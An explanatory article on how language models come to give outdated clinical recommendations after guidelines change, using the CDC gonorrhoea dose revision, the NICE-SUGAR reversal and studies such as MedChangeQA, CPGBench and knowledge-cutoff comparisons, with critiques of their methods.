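# Outdated clinical recommendations from language models after guideline changes

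## How clinical guidelines change and how a language model learns them

In a clinical practice guideline, a professional society or public body recommends how doctors should screen for, diagnose or treat a condition. These bodies revise their guidelines as evidence accumulates, and each revision supersedes earlier recommendations by replacing, narrowing, widening or withdrawing them. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn most of what they can state about medicine from text written before a fixed date. Their answers may therefore include a dose, a screening age or a drug that the guideline no longer recommends. Researchers have only recently begun to test how often this happens and which step in building a model causes it.

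### Who writes guidelines, and how they grade them

In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a federal agency, issues guidance on infectious disease, and two professional societies, the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association, jointly write guidelines on heart disease. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), a public body, writes guidelines for England, and the World Health Organization writes them for all countries. Revising a guideline is slow. In a typical case, described by St. Cyr, Barbee and colleagues (2020) in *Update to CDC's Treatment Guidelines for Gonococcal Infection, 2020*, CDC staff and outside experts framed their questions in 2018, screened more than 2,200 abstracts, reviewed 248 articles and met in 2019, and the agency published the new recommendation in December 2020.

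A panel usually rates both the strength of a recommendation and the quality of the evidence behind it. In the American cardiology guidelines, a class I recommendation means that doctors should carry out the procedure or give the treatment, and a separate level of evidence ranges from several randomised trials down to expert opinion. A class I recommendation sometimes rests on expert opinion alone. A revision can also change only the strength of the advice, from "should" to "may", and leave the drug and dose the same. A model that repeats the older wording is then out of date, but the error is easy to overlook.

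*Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) lists events that can prompt a guideline revision: a new study, a change in policy or law, the withdrawal of a drug or a warning about its safety, and data showing that the disease now behaves differently.

### A revised dose and a reversed practice

The CDC's 2020 change to its gonorrhoea treatment guideline was an ordinary revision. Since 2010 the agency had recommended a single 250 mg injection of the antibiotic ceftriaxone with a 1 g oral dose of another antibiotic, azithromycin. It now recommends 500 mg of ceftriaxone, or 1 g for people who weigh 150 kg or more, without azithromycin. If chlamydia has not been ruled out, it adds a week of the antibiotic doxycycline.

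The CDC dropped azithromycin because the share of gonorrhoea samples with reduced susceptibility to it had risen from 0.6% in 2013 to 4.6% in 2018, and because of concern about the drug's effect on other bacteria in the body. Resistance to ceftriaxone remained rare, but the CDC doubled the dose because modelling suggested that the drug's concentration must stay above the level that inhibits the bacterium for some 20 to 24 hours, which 250 mg does not reliably achieve against the less susceptible strains. In mice, 5 mg per kilogram of body weight was the lowest dose that cleared a susceptible strain every time. An injection of 500 mg delivers that much to a person of 100 kg, whereas 250 mg delivers only about 3 mg per kilogram to someone of 80 kg. This evidence is indirect, and St. Cyr and colleagues acknowledge that no human data existed on how long the concentration has to stay up. They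 also allow that the earlier advice to add azithromycin may have slowed the spread of resistance to ceftriaxone.

The 500 mg dose is still current. The NYC Health Department's *New Gonorrhea Treatment Options* (2026), an April letter to the city's clinicians, keeps it as the first-line treatment even though the US Food and Drug Administration approved two new oral drugs for gonorrhoea in December 2025. The department reserves the new drugs for people with few or no other options.

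A medical reversal, by contrast, occurs when better evidence shows that an established practice does not help or does harm. Tight control of blood sugar in intensive care is a standard example. Critically ill patients often have high blood sugar, and those who do tend to fare worse. In a 2001 trial in Leuven, Belgium, surgical intensive-care patients were less likely to die if doctors used insulin to keep their blood sugar at 80 to 110 mg per decilitre (Wiki Journal Club, *NICE-SUGAR*). The same centre did not reproduce the benefit in medical patients in 2006, and other trials had conflicting results, but many professional organisations still recommended tight control.

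The NICE-SUGAR trial (unrelated to the English institute NICE) tested the practice on a much larger scale. In *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients*, Finfer, Chittock and colleagues (2009) randomly assigned 6,104 adults in the intensive-care units of 42 hospitals to a target of either 81 to 108 mg per decilitre or the conventional 180 or less. Within 90 days, 829 patients (27.5%) had died under tight control and 751 (24.9%) under conventional control, or about one additional death for every 38 patients treated the recommended way (odds ratio 1.14, 95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.28). Dangerously low blood sugar occurred in 6.8% of the tightly controlled patients and 0.5% of the others. Staff knew each patient's target because they ran the insulin protocol, but whether a patient died within 90 days leaves little room for judgement.

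Revisions and reversals pose different problems for a language model. After a revision like the CDC's, the old and new texts agree on nearly everything except a number and a drug name, so the change is easy to miss. After a reversal, the old literature is full of sincere, well-referenced arguments for the harmful practice, and nothing in their wording shows that they were later refuted.

### How often guidance changes

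The most direct evidence of how guidelines change comes from comparing successive versions. In *Durability of Class I American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association*, Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) looked for every class I recommendation from 11 cardiology guidelines in the next version of each. Of 619 recommendations, the later versions kept 495 (80.0%), downgraded or reversed 57 (9.2%) and omitted 67 (10.8%). The share kept ranged from 15.4% in one guideline to 94.1% in another. The later versions kept 90.5% of recommendations based on several randomised trials, compared with 73.7% of those based on opinion.

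About one in five of the strongest recommendations in a well-studied field did not survive a single revision. Omitted recommendations are harder to judge, because the committee may have thought them wrong or just too obvious to repeat. It is therefore not clearly an error for a model to still give one.

Recommendations change sooner where research moves faster. During the pandemic, NICE kept its COVID-19 advice as "living" guidelines, which staff checked against new evidence every week and updated one recommendation at a time. McFarlane and colleagues, who work at NICE, followed 1,182 of these recommendations and found that they lasted a median of 739 days. The median was 335 days for drug recommendations and 775 days for other treatments. An earlier analysis found that whole NICE guidelines lasted a median of 60 months. The pace of change during the pandemic was surely near the fastest in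 medicine, and the figures include withdrawals and editorial changes that did not contradict earlier advice, but they show that advice about which drug to give can go out of date in under a year.

Counts of reversals look more alarming and need more care. *A decade of reversal* (2013) covers the original articles that one high-impact journal published from 2001 to 2010. Of the 363 articles that tested an established practice, 146 (40.2%) reversed it and 138 (38.0%) reaffirmed it. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) found 396 reversals among 3,017 randomised trials (13%). Much of the gap between the two reversal rates comes from the choice of denominator. The 2019 total includes 1,373 trials that tested something new and so could not have reversed an established practice; without them the share rises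 to about 24%. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* (Haslam, Gill and colleagues, 2021), by some of the same researchers, adds 64 reversals from three cancer journals over ten years.

These percentages do not measure the share of medical practice that is wrong, because researchers tend to run trials on practices that somebody already doubts, and prominent journals favour surprising results. A reversal in a journal also does not by itself change a guideline. When Herrera-Perez and colleagues looked for systematic reviews of their 396 practices, reviews confirmed the reversal for 209, were inconclusive for 109 and did not exist for the remaining 78.

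### One recommendation on its way into a model

Follow the gonorrhoea dose through the making of a model, and the old version can get in at almost every stage.

Developers begin with pre-training, in which they run an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, through the model and adjust its internal numbers, the weights, so that it predicts each next word a little better. Parametric knowledge is what the model can then state from those weights alone, with no document supplied. Pre-training does not by itself favour recent text, so a sentence about gonorrhoea from 2012 counts as much as one from 2022 unless the developers decide otherwise. In *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) attribute what they call internal knowledge conflict, in which a model treats an old and a new recommendation as equally valid,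 to this mixture of dates. They took the explanation from earlier work and tested it through the models' answers, without examining any training text.

Outdated treatment advice remains on the web alongside current advice, and some of it looks new to a reader who can see no date. Kitsap Public Health's *Sexually Transmitted Diseases STD Treatment Guidelines Key Updates*, an undated page for clinicians in a Washington State county, still gave 250 mg of ceftriaxone plus azithromycin for gonorrhoea in a copy from November 2025, almost five years after the CDC had changed its advice. Under the heading "key updates", it also describes doxycycline as "no longer recommended" alongside ceftriaxone, although current guidance adds doxycycline when chlamydia remains possible. Pharmacist's Letter's *New STD treatment guidelines* describes CDC guidelines from 1998 as "just released" and gives a ceftriaxone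 dose of 125 mg. It also lists ciprofloxacin, which belongs to a family of antibiotics that the CDC stopped recommending for gonorrhoea in 2007 because resistant strains had spread.

Recent, careful documents also contain old recommendations. An announcement of a change has to mention what it replaces, so the CDC's own 2020 notice contains both the 250 mg and 500 mg regimens. The NYC Health Department's 2026 letter recommends ceftriaxone alone, but reports that the new oral drugs did about as well in trials as "the standard treatment of ceftriaxone plus azithromycin". Current guidance also still includes azithromycin, combined with gentamicin, for patients who cannot take ceftriaxone. Filtering out old web pages would therefore not remove the old regimen from the training text.

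A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its pre-training text contains little or nothing. A model whose cutoff falls before December 2020 cannot have learned the 500 mg recommendation from that text. If the cutoff falls a few months later, the new dose may appear in only a small number of documents, compared with ten years' worth of documents that give the old one. A cutoff later than a revision therefore does not guarantee that the model learned to recommend the new dose.

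After pre-training, developers fine-tune the model on example answers, which people write or other models generate. An example from 2019 that recommends 250 mg teaches the model that dose, and it stays in the dataset until someone removes it. Developers then collect preference labels, for which a rater compares two answers to the same question and marks the better one. A doctor who learned the old regimen and missed the update may well prefer the answer that contains it, and doctors' habits often change more slowly than guidelines do. Developers commonly use these labels to train a reward model, a second model whose scores for answers guide further training of the language model. This extends the rater's outdated judgement to questions the rater never saw. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model,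 but it still learns from the raters' labels. Outdated advice can also enter through an answer key, the set of answers counted as correct when developers test or reward a model. If the key still lists 250 mg, a model loses points for giving the current dose.

The last point at which information can reach the model is when a user asks a question. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches documents at that time and gives them to the model along with the question. In the system that Wu and colleagues built, software converts the question and each stored passage into lists of numbers, then picks the two passages closest to the question. Closeness reflects similar subject and wording, not date. Their store held only current recommendations, but a system that searches the open web could just as easily retrieve the Kitsap page.

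Even when a model has the right document, it may use only part of it. It might raise the dose to 500 mg but omit the doxycycline, the larger dose for heavier patients, or the follow-up test that the CDC recommends for throat infections. Full incorporation means that the answer includes every clinically relevant part of the revised recommendation.

### Four failures that look alike

If a model gives a wrong answer about how to treat uncomplicated gonorrhoea in the United States, the simplest possibility is that it is repeating the old recommendation, 250 mg of ceftriaxone with azithromycin. This is what people usually mean by outdated advice. It implies that the old version is in the model's weights or in a document the system retrieved, and that the model based its answer on it.

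But the model may never have learned either version, which is unlikely for gonorrhoea but quite likely for a recommendation about a rare disease. In that case, its answer is a guess. If the test offers only the old and new versions, the model will pick the old one half the time, and the scorer will mistake those guesses for outdated knowledge.

A model may also accept both versions of a recommendation. It may agree in one conversation that 250 mg with azithromycin is correct, and in another that 500 mg alone is correct. A test that includes only one of the two questions cannot detect this. Wu and colleagues measure it by taking every pair of versions in which the model endorses at least one and calculating the share in which it endorses both. If a model endorses at least one version in 80 pairs and both in 40, the ratio is 0.5. A high ratio could mean that the weights hold two competing recommendations,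 or that the model tends to agree with whatever recommendation it is asked about.

A model can also mix old and new guidelines into a regimen that neither recommends. For example, 500 mg of ceftriaxone plus 1 g of azithromycin for gonorrhea combines the ceftriaxone dose from the CDC's 2020 regimen with the azithromycin from its 2015 regimen. A grader who checks only the ceftriaxone dose would mark this answer correct, while one who looks for azithromycin would mark it outdated.

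Which of these failures a test can detect depends on where its old recommendations come from. Wu and colleagues wrote theirs by altering current recommendations. This ensures that the two versions clearly differ, but a model that endorses an altered recommendation is not necessarily recalling anything, because no one may ever have given that advice. To show that a model repeats old guidance, a test must use recommendations that some body issued and later changed, and preferably questions that require the model to supply the answer itself. The remedy also depends on the type of failure. A model that never learned a recommendation may need only the guideline document, whereas one that has thoroughly learned the old version may keep giving it even when the new text is in its prompt.

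## Cochrane reviews that changed their conclusions, and the weight of older training text

Cochrane, an international organisation, publishes systematic reviews, which weigh together the trials on one medical question. It updates many of its reviews as new trials appear, and sometimes an update reaches a different conclusion. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) used these changes in *Facts Fade Fast* to test whether language models still give the earlier conclusion. Both the earlier and later conclusions come from the medical literature, whereas Wu and colleagues wrote their altered recommendations themselves. Cochrane reviews are summaries of evidence, not guidelines, but panels that write guidelines often draw on them.

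### Building the questions

The three researchers, at the Technical University of Munich, downloaded the abstracts of all Cochrane reviews listed in PubMed, the largest database of medical papers, from 2000 to January 2024. They gave each abstract to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, which turned the review's objective into a yes-or-no question and sorted its conclusion into one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough information. They told the model to use "not enough information" only when a review reached no answer, and to choose supported or refuted even when the reviewers had low certainty. The resulting dataset, MedRevQA, has 16,501 questions, of which 6,499 are labelled supported, 3,124 refuted and 6,878 not enough information.

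Of these records, 12,122 come from reviews that were never updated. The other 4,379 are successive versions of 1,535 reviews, with two to nine versions each. The verdict changed in 512 of the 1,535 reviews (33%), slightly more than the 20 to 30% that earlier studies of Cochrane reviews found. These 512 form MedChangeQA, which pairs each question with the latest verdict and the most recent outdated one.

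A physician and one of the authors, who has a background in biomedical engineering, checked 100 random examples from the larger set and judged 95% of the questions and 92% of the verdicts correct. The model had often confused "refuted" with "not enough information". The two annotators then checked and corrected the verdicts for all 512 changed questions by hand, because one wrong verdict in a pair of versions is enough to create a false change. This check would not have caught changes that the automatic labelling missed among the other 1,023 reviews.

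### Antibiotics for repeated urinary infections

One of the 512 questions asks whether long-term antibiotics help prevent repeated urinary tract infections in children. The latest verdict is "supported", based on *Long-term antibiotics for preventing recurrent urinary tract infection in children* by Williams and Craig (2019). They concluded that the drugs may reduce the risk of another infection, but that the benefit may be small and doctors must weigh it against bacterial resistance. The outdated verdict is "not enough information", because an earlier conclusion was that large, properly randomised studies were still needed.

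Vladika and colleagues date that earlier conclusion to 2011, but it comes from the 2006 version, which had five trials with 406 children comparing antibiotics with a placebo or no treatment. In the 2011 version, the reviewers concluded that antibiotics "appear to reduce the risk". All the trials together showed no clear effect (risk ratio 0.75, 95% confidence interval 0.36 to 1.53), but those at low risk of bias showed a reduction (0.68, 0.48 to 0.95). The 2019 estimates are almost the same. The conclusion therefore changed eight years earlier than the example suggests, and text with the newer conclusion had more than a decade to enter the tested models' training data.

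The two verdicts still hold despite this mistake, but the three labels leave out a lot. Between 2011 and 2019 the reviewers' wording became more cautious, from "appear to reduce" to "may reduce", and in the 2019 summary for general readers they reserved the treatment for children at high risk. The label "supported" covers all of this. The 2006 review also made no recommendation that a later one withdrew. Many children were already taking these antibiotics, and the reviewers thought the evidence was too limited to judge them.

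In MedChangeQA, the outdated verdicts are 152 supported, 123 refuted and 237 not enough information, while the latest are 221, 131 and 160. The most common change is therefore from "not enough information" to a definite verdict. A model that still expresses doubt is behind the evidence, but this is usually a milder error than recommending a treatment the evidence no longer supports. Most errors of the second kind would have to come from the 152 questions whose old verdict was "supported".

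### How the eight models scored

Vladika and colleagues gave each model only the question, with no document, and asked it to choose a verdict and explain it briefly. They scored the answers first against the outdated verdicts and then against the latest ones. Six of the eight models are general-purpose, and the other two, PMC-LLaMA and BioMistral, had further training on biomedical papers. All eight date from August 2023 to January 2025, so the results may not hold for current models.

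Their main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall for each verdict. For the verdict "supported", precision (P) is the share of the model's "supported" answers that the answer key also marks as supported, and recall (R) is the share of the questions marked "supported" in the key that the model answers that way. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), and the reported score is the plain average over the three verdicts. The researchers subtract a model's F1 on the outdated key from its F1 on the latest key and take a negative difference as a sign of outdated knowledge.

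The last three rows of this table show what an answerer with no medical knowledge would score on average, calculated from the published counts of verdicts.

| Answerer | Outdated verdict given (%) | Average recall, outdated key (%) | Average recall, latest key (%) | F1, latest minus outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.4 | 38.9 | 34.5 | −3.0 |
| Mistral 24B | 38.7 | 37.6 | 35.5 | −0.2 |
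| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.2 | 36.6 | 39.3 | +7.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35.4 | 37.1 | 30.8 | −4.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.6 | 38.6 | 35.1 | −1.7 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 32.0 | 35.3 | 35.7 | +3.9 |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 37.3 | 39.8 | 34.3 | −2.8 |
| BioMistral 7B | 37.1 | 37.2 | 35.5 | −1.0 |
| Random guessing | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | +0.2 |
| Always "not enough information" | 46.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | −5.2 |
| Always "supported" | 29.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 | +4.8 |

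(The paper prints differences of +2.9 for OLMo 2 and −1.5 for BioMistral, but the F1 scores beside them give the values shown here.)

The eight models gave the outdated verdict in 32.0% to 40.6% of their answers. There are only three verdicts, so random guessing would pick the outdated one a third of the time. "Not enough information" is the outdated verdict for 46.3% of the questions and the latest verdict for only 31.3%, so always giving that answer would produce the outdated verdict more often than any of the models did. "Supported" is the outdated verdict for 29.7% of the questions and the latest verdict for 43.2%.

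The F1 difference has the same weakness. If a model always answers "not enough information", it has 46.3% precision and 100% recall for that verdict on the outdated key, giving an F1 of 63.3. It scores zero on the other two verdicts, so its average is 21.1. On the latest key, the same answers average 15.9. The difference of −5.2 would suggest the most outdated knowledge in the table, even though the answers required no knowledge. Seven of the eight models fall between −5.2 and +4.8, a range that answering habits alone can produce. The exception is Llama 3.3, at +7.4.

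Such a habit is likely because "not enough information" is ambiguous. The prompts defined it as a lack of research, but a model that had no training text on the question could well choose it too. In nearly half the cases, the scorer would then record an outdated belief.

Average recall is a fairer measure, because a model that ignores the question would score 33.3% on both keys. Six of the eight models score higher on the outdated key, and the average across all eight is 37.6% on that key and 35.1% on the latest. With 512 questions, guessing would usually score within about four points of 33.3%. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and PMC-LLaMA exceed that range on the outdated key, and Mistral is borderline. Only Llama exceeds it on the latest key. The models therefore seem to lean slightly towards older verdicts. They were poor at giving either verdict on the questions where Cochrane changed its conclusions,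 and did better on the full set, where average recall ranged from 37.6% to 46.3%.

Vladika and colleagues acknowledge that the F1 difference is an imperfect proxy, but they also read many of the explanations and report that old references were the most common reason for a wrong verdict. In one convincing example, Mistral was asked whether probiotics reduce the risk of a dangerous bowel disease in very premature babies. It answered "supported" and cited a 2014 Cochrane review that had urged a change in practice, but the 2023 update called for more trials. A weaker example concerns preventive malaria drugs for people with sickle cell disease. Cochrane found too little evidence on the drugs in 2006 and found them beneficial in 2019. Llama answered "refuted", which the researchers call outdated, although it matches neither version.

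In their abstract, Vladika and colleagues describe a "consistent reliance on outdated knowledge across all models". In the conference proceedings version, they write more mildly that all the models "exhibit memorization of outdated knowledge to some extent". The milder claim is closer to the data. Some models have memorised some superseded conclusions, and most lean slightly towards the older ones. But the 32.0% to 40.6% cannot be used as a rate of outdated advice, since guessing alone accounts for most of it.

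A better test also includes wrong answers that were never recommended. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) placed two invented but plausible options beside the current and the outdated recommendation. GPT-5 chose the outdated one in 15.1% of its answers and an invented one in 2.9%. If it had picked among the wrong options at random, it would have chosen an invented one twice as often as the outdated one, so this is much stronger evidence that models tend to choose outdated recommendations over other wrong answers.

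### Older reviews in the training text

Vladika and colleagues also sorted the full set of questions by the year of the review. The average F1 score of five models was lower for every year after 2016 than for any year up to then.

A knowledge cutoff alone cannot explain the models' poor scores. The researchers put the cutoff of all the models in 2023, with October for GPT-4o and December for Llama 3.3, which could explain poor scores on reviews from 2023 and 2024. But a review from 2017 had been public for about six years by then, so it could have appeared many times in the models' training text.

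The researchers suggest that a model may learn an older review's conclusion more firmly because it appears more often in the training text. Older reviews have had more time to spread through later papers, news reports and health websites. Most developers keep their training text secret, but OLMo 2's developers publish theirs, so anyone can check whether older reviews appear more often. The researchers used Infini-gram, a tool that counts exact strings of words in very large collections of text, to search a collection called Dolma. The name of Cochrane's journal appeared 144,493 times. They then searched for the title of each review in MedRevQA, and both the mean and the median number of mentions fell almost steadily from the oldest reviews to the newest.

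The count supports the claim that older reviews are more common in training text. It is much weaker evidence for the rest of the explanation, partly because Cochrane can keep the same title when it updates a review. The antibiotics review had the same title in 2006, 2011 and 2019, so a search for that title cannot separate mentions of the old conclusion from mentions of the new one. For reviews like this, which are the ones that matter for outdated advice, the falling curve compares different reviews, not versions of the same review. A mention may also be just an entry in a reference list, which gives the title but not the conclusion.

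Vladika and colleagues searched version 1.7 of Dolma as the training text of OLMo 2, but Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, who retrained OLMo 2 models for *Rewriting History* (2025), name a different collection, OLMo 2 Mix 1124. A similar pattern may well hold in that collection, but checking would require a separate count. OLMo 2 was also the only model whose supposed training text Vladika and colleagues searched, and it gave the outdated verdict least often of the eight.

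The decline by year could have other causes. Newer reviews may address narrower questions. Reviewers may also have become more cautious in their wording, as in the antibiotics review, which would change the mix of verdicts and therefore the F1 score. Frequency is a plausible cause, but it is one of several things that vary with the year of the review. Guan and colleagues also suggest frequency as the explanation for a gradual decline in accuracy on newer guidelines, and they did not test it either.

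### Experiments that change the training text

Outside medicine, it is well established that how often a fact occurs in the training text correlates with how likely a model is to recall it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed a model through pre-training in several languages and found this correlation from an early stage onwards. *LMEnt* (2025) found the same overall pattern, but its models forgot some facts that occur more than a thousand times and learned some that occur ten times or fewer.

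Showing that frequency is a cause requires changing the text and training again. Nadkarni and colleagues did this with two OLMo 2 models, of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They picked simple facts that a model had just learned during pre-training, such as the capital of France, and found the documents it had recently trained on that contained both names, "Paris" and "France". They replaced those documents with unrelated ones and repeated that stretch of training. Accuracy on the chosen facts fell, while accuracy on other facts barely changed. When they moved documents with both names to an earlier point in training, the models learned the facts sooner.

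So the number of relevant documents affects what a model learns, but doesn't fully explain it. Without any documents containing both names in that stretch, the models still scored 31 to 67 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer. Learning stopped completely only when the researchers replaced every document that contained either name, which was 17% to 44% of the text. They suggest that earlier text, or chains of documents that connect the two names indirectly, may explain the remaining learning. A model might similarly learn an old dose from case reports and exam questions that never mention the guideline, which a count of guideline titles would miss.

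Variety of wording also matters. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters learned twenty invented facts in sequence. After the twentieth, it correctly answered 2.9% of questions about the first nineteen if the training had repeated the same statements, and 36.8% if it had used varied examples. An old recommendation probably has this advantage over a new one, because it has been reworded over the years in textbooks, leaflets and lecture notes, while much of the early text about a revision may copy the announcement.

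Dates affect what a model learns even when the number of mentions is equal. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, invented 25,000 people whose employers and other details change between 2000 and 2024, with 1,000 records for each person. They trained some small models on the records in date order and others on the same records in random order. The models trained in date order did best on the most recent details and forgot earlier ones. Those trained in random order did well on all the years, but when a fact changes between years, a model can tell its values apart only by using the date. Ordinary pre-training text mixes old and new in much the same way, and a page with no date, like the one from Kitsap Public Health, gives a model no way to tell the two versions apart.

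Zhao and Zhu then taught each model a new fact, either a correction or a detail about someone new. The models trained in date order needed 27% to 58% fewer training steps before the new value became more probable than any alternative. For one pair of the smallest models, a correction took 51 steps instead of 88. The reduction grew with model size, but even the largest of these models had only 682 million parameters, and invented biographies are far tidier than medical writing. If the result carries over to larger models and medical text, the usual practice of mixing dates in training makes a model harder to correct later, as well as leaving it with several versions of the same advice.

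A model may also have learned the new version and still give the old one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examines facts that change over time, such as who holds an office, and finds cases in which a model's default answer is outdated although the newer fact is recoverable from its weights. The rate of such cases ranged from 4.1% to 10.3% across four models. Altering the internal signals of a single layer flipped 72% to 85% of those answers, so missing knowledge doesn't fully explain them. How often each version appears in the training text might therefore affect which one a model gives when the question mentions no date more than it affects whether the model learns the revision.

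A newer document in the prompt may also help less when its subject is common in training text. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) compared 31 models and found that, for such subjects, they tend to give a memorised answer rather than a conflicting one from the prompt, although model families differ a good deal.

None of these experiments compares an old medical recommendation with a new one, but the method of Nadkarni and colleagues could. Starting from a partly trained OLMo 2, researchers could remove documents that give the 250 mg dose of ceftriaxone for gonorrhoea, or add documents that give 500 mg, then repeat the training and ask the model for the dose. If the answer changed with the proportion of documents giving each dose while everything else stayed the same, this would show that document frequency can cause outdated advice.

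## Guideline versions before and after the knowledge cutoff

The knowledge cutoff, though the simplest explanation for outdated advice, does not seem to be the only one. If it were, a model would reproduce all earlier guidelines about equally well and no later ones, but in the Cochrane tests, Vladika and colleagues found lower scores even for reviews that had been public for years. Guidelines allow a closer test because each has dated versions that researchers can place before or after a cutoff.

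### A 2023 test scored against 2021 guidelines

Chen, Kann and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots for Cancer Treatment Information*, asked GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, how to treat breast, prostate and lung cancer. They compared its answers with the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of US cancer centres. Although they did this in March 2023, they used the 2021 guidelines because the model's training text ended in September 2021.

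The team asked about each of 26 diagnoses in four differently worded prompts, for a total of 104, and three oncologists scored each answer. GPT-3.5 recommended at least one treatment in 102 answers, and all of them included a treatment the NCCN recommended in 2021. But 35 of the 102 (34.3%) also included at least one treatment that departed from the guidelines. In 13 answers, the oncologists found a treatment that was not part of any recommended regimen, such as local treatment for advanced disease.

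A 2021 answer key is fair because it covers only what the model could have learned, but it is less informative for a patient who asked the question in 2023. If the NCCN had dropped a treatment in 2022, an answer that recommended it would still have counted as correct, so outdated advice caused by the cutoff could not lower the score. The score also does not show how many of the 35 mixed answers were out of date even by 2021 standards, because a treatment that the NCCN had abandoned years earlier and one that suits a different stage of cancer would both count as departures.

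The oncologists checked the 13 answers with invented treatments against the 2023 guidelines and found that the NCCN had not since adopted any of those treatments. This check could detect only recommendations that were newer than the guidelines used for scoring. To find outdated recommendations, the oncologists would also have had to score the remaining treatments against the 2023 guidelines.

### Models on either side of a COVID-19 revision

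Another approach is to compare models whose cutoffs fall before and after one revision. *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?*, a 2025 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, does this with the Infectious Diseases Society of America's COVID-19 treatment guideline. The researchers compared version 5.0.0, dated 25 August 2021, with version 11.0.0, dated 26 June 2023. They automatically generated 363 multiple-choice questions about recommendations that had changed, and gave every model the same questions with identical prompts.

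GPT-4o, GPT-5 and LLaMA-3.3-70B, whose presumed cutoffs fall after June 2023, all scored above 90%. GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-13B, which have earlier cutoffs, did significantly worse. The researchers conclude that the improvement comes from more recent training text and not just from more parameters. *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy and User Trust?* (2026), a later version with the same questions and results, attributes the improvement to more recent data alone.

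That conclusion is too strong, because the models with later cutoffs are also more capable. LLaMA-3.3-70B has more than five times as many parameters as LLaMA-2-13B and belongs to a later generation, and GPT-4o would outperform GPT-3.5 on most medical questions, old or new. Using two model families does not solve this, since the newer models are more capable in both.

Questions about unchanged recommendations would help separate the two causes. If an older model scored 55% on changed recommendations and 90% on unchanged ones, while a newer model scored above 90% on both, the older model's weakness would be specific to revised recommendations. If the older model scored 55% on both, it would be a weaker model in general. All 363 questions concern changed recommendations, so they cannot distinguish these cases.

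Chen and colleagues put the cutoff of their GPT-3.5 model in September 2021, only weeks after version 5.0.0 appeared. If the workshop researchers used a model with the same cutoff, its training data would have included little about version 5.0.0 beyond advice repeated from earlier guidance. Some of its wrong answers may therefore be guesses rather than outdated recommendations. Several versions also came between 5.0.0 and 11.0.0, so some of the "new" advice was probably public well before June 2023.

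The study still supports the narrower claim that models with later cutoffs can answer questions about a revised guideline very well, at least for a disease as widely written about as COVID-19. It does not show how much of their advantage comes from their cutoff dates.

### Whether a model knows the guideline at all

A wrong answer about a revised guideline is hard to interpret unless we know how often the model gets guidelines wrong in general. *Healthy LLMs?* (2025) tests general knowledge of official advice with more than 8,000 questions on 687 current UK government documents. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, Wang and Chen (2025) found that GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 answered questions from structured guideline recommendations more accurately than questions from Cochrane reviews or the narrative guidance that insurers use.

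*A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents the broadest test, CPGBench. It draws on 3,418 guideline documents from nine countries and regions and two international organisations, dated 2015 to August 2025. GPT-4o extracted 32,155 recommendations from these documents, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote a conversation for each one in which a doctor gives a patient the recommended advice.

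The team used each conversation for two tasks. In the detection task, a model reads the whole conversation, identifies any clinical recommendation in it and gives the title of its source guideline. In the adherence task, the conversation stops just before the doctor gives the recommendation, and the model writes the next reply. GPT-4o then judges whether that reply contains the recommendation.

The eight models identified 71.1% to 89.6% of the recommendations but named the right guideline for only 3.6% to 29.7%. In the adherence task, they gave the recommended advice in 21.8% to 63.2% of conversations. GPT-5 scored highest on both naming the guideline and adherence.

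Tan and colleagues treat detection as evidence that a model knows the guideline, and adherence as evidence that it can apply what it knows. Detection is doubtful evidence of knowledge, because the recommendation is already in the conversation and a careful reader with no medical training could find much of it. The scores support this objection, since Llama3-8B, a small model, detected 79.4% of the recommendations and GPT-5 detected 79.5%, yet GPT-5 followed almost three times as many. Much of what Tan and colleagues call a gap between knowing and doing may be a gap between reading advice and recalling it.

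Naming a guideline's title requires memory, and even GPT-5 failed about seven times in ten. Most models did better with guidelines from the United Kingdom, the United States and the World Health Organization. Four of them could not name any guideline from the European Society of Neurogastroenterology and Motility, the smaller of the two international bodies. A model can recommend the right treatment without being able to identify the guideline it comes from, but it is then poorly equipped to detect that the guideline has a newer version.

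Adherence is closest to ordinary use, since the model gets no answer options and isn't told that a guideline applies. But the percentages are imprecise, because the automatic judge had to call each reply either adherent or not. Clinicians and medical students checked 600 of the replies and judged about 44% to be partial matches, which the automatic judge split fairly evenly between the two labels. Its agreement with the human raters was substantial only on the replies they had marked as clearly right or clearly wrong.

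CPGBench may also contain superseded guidelines. The team excluded documents that a website had marked as archived, but kept those with no stated status if they dated from 2015 or later. A model that gave the newest advice could therefore lose a point for not matching an older document. This may explain some of the measured non-adherence, but Tan and colleagues do not estimate how much.

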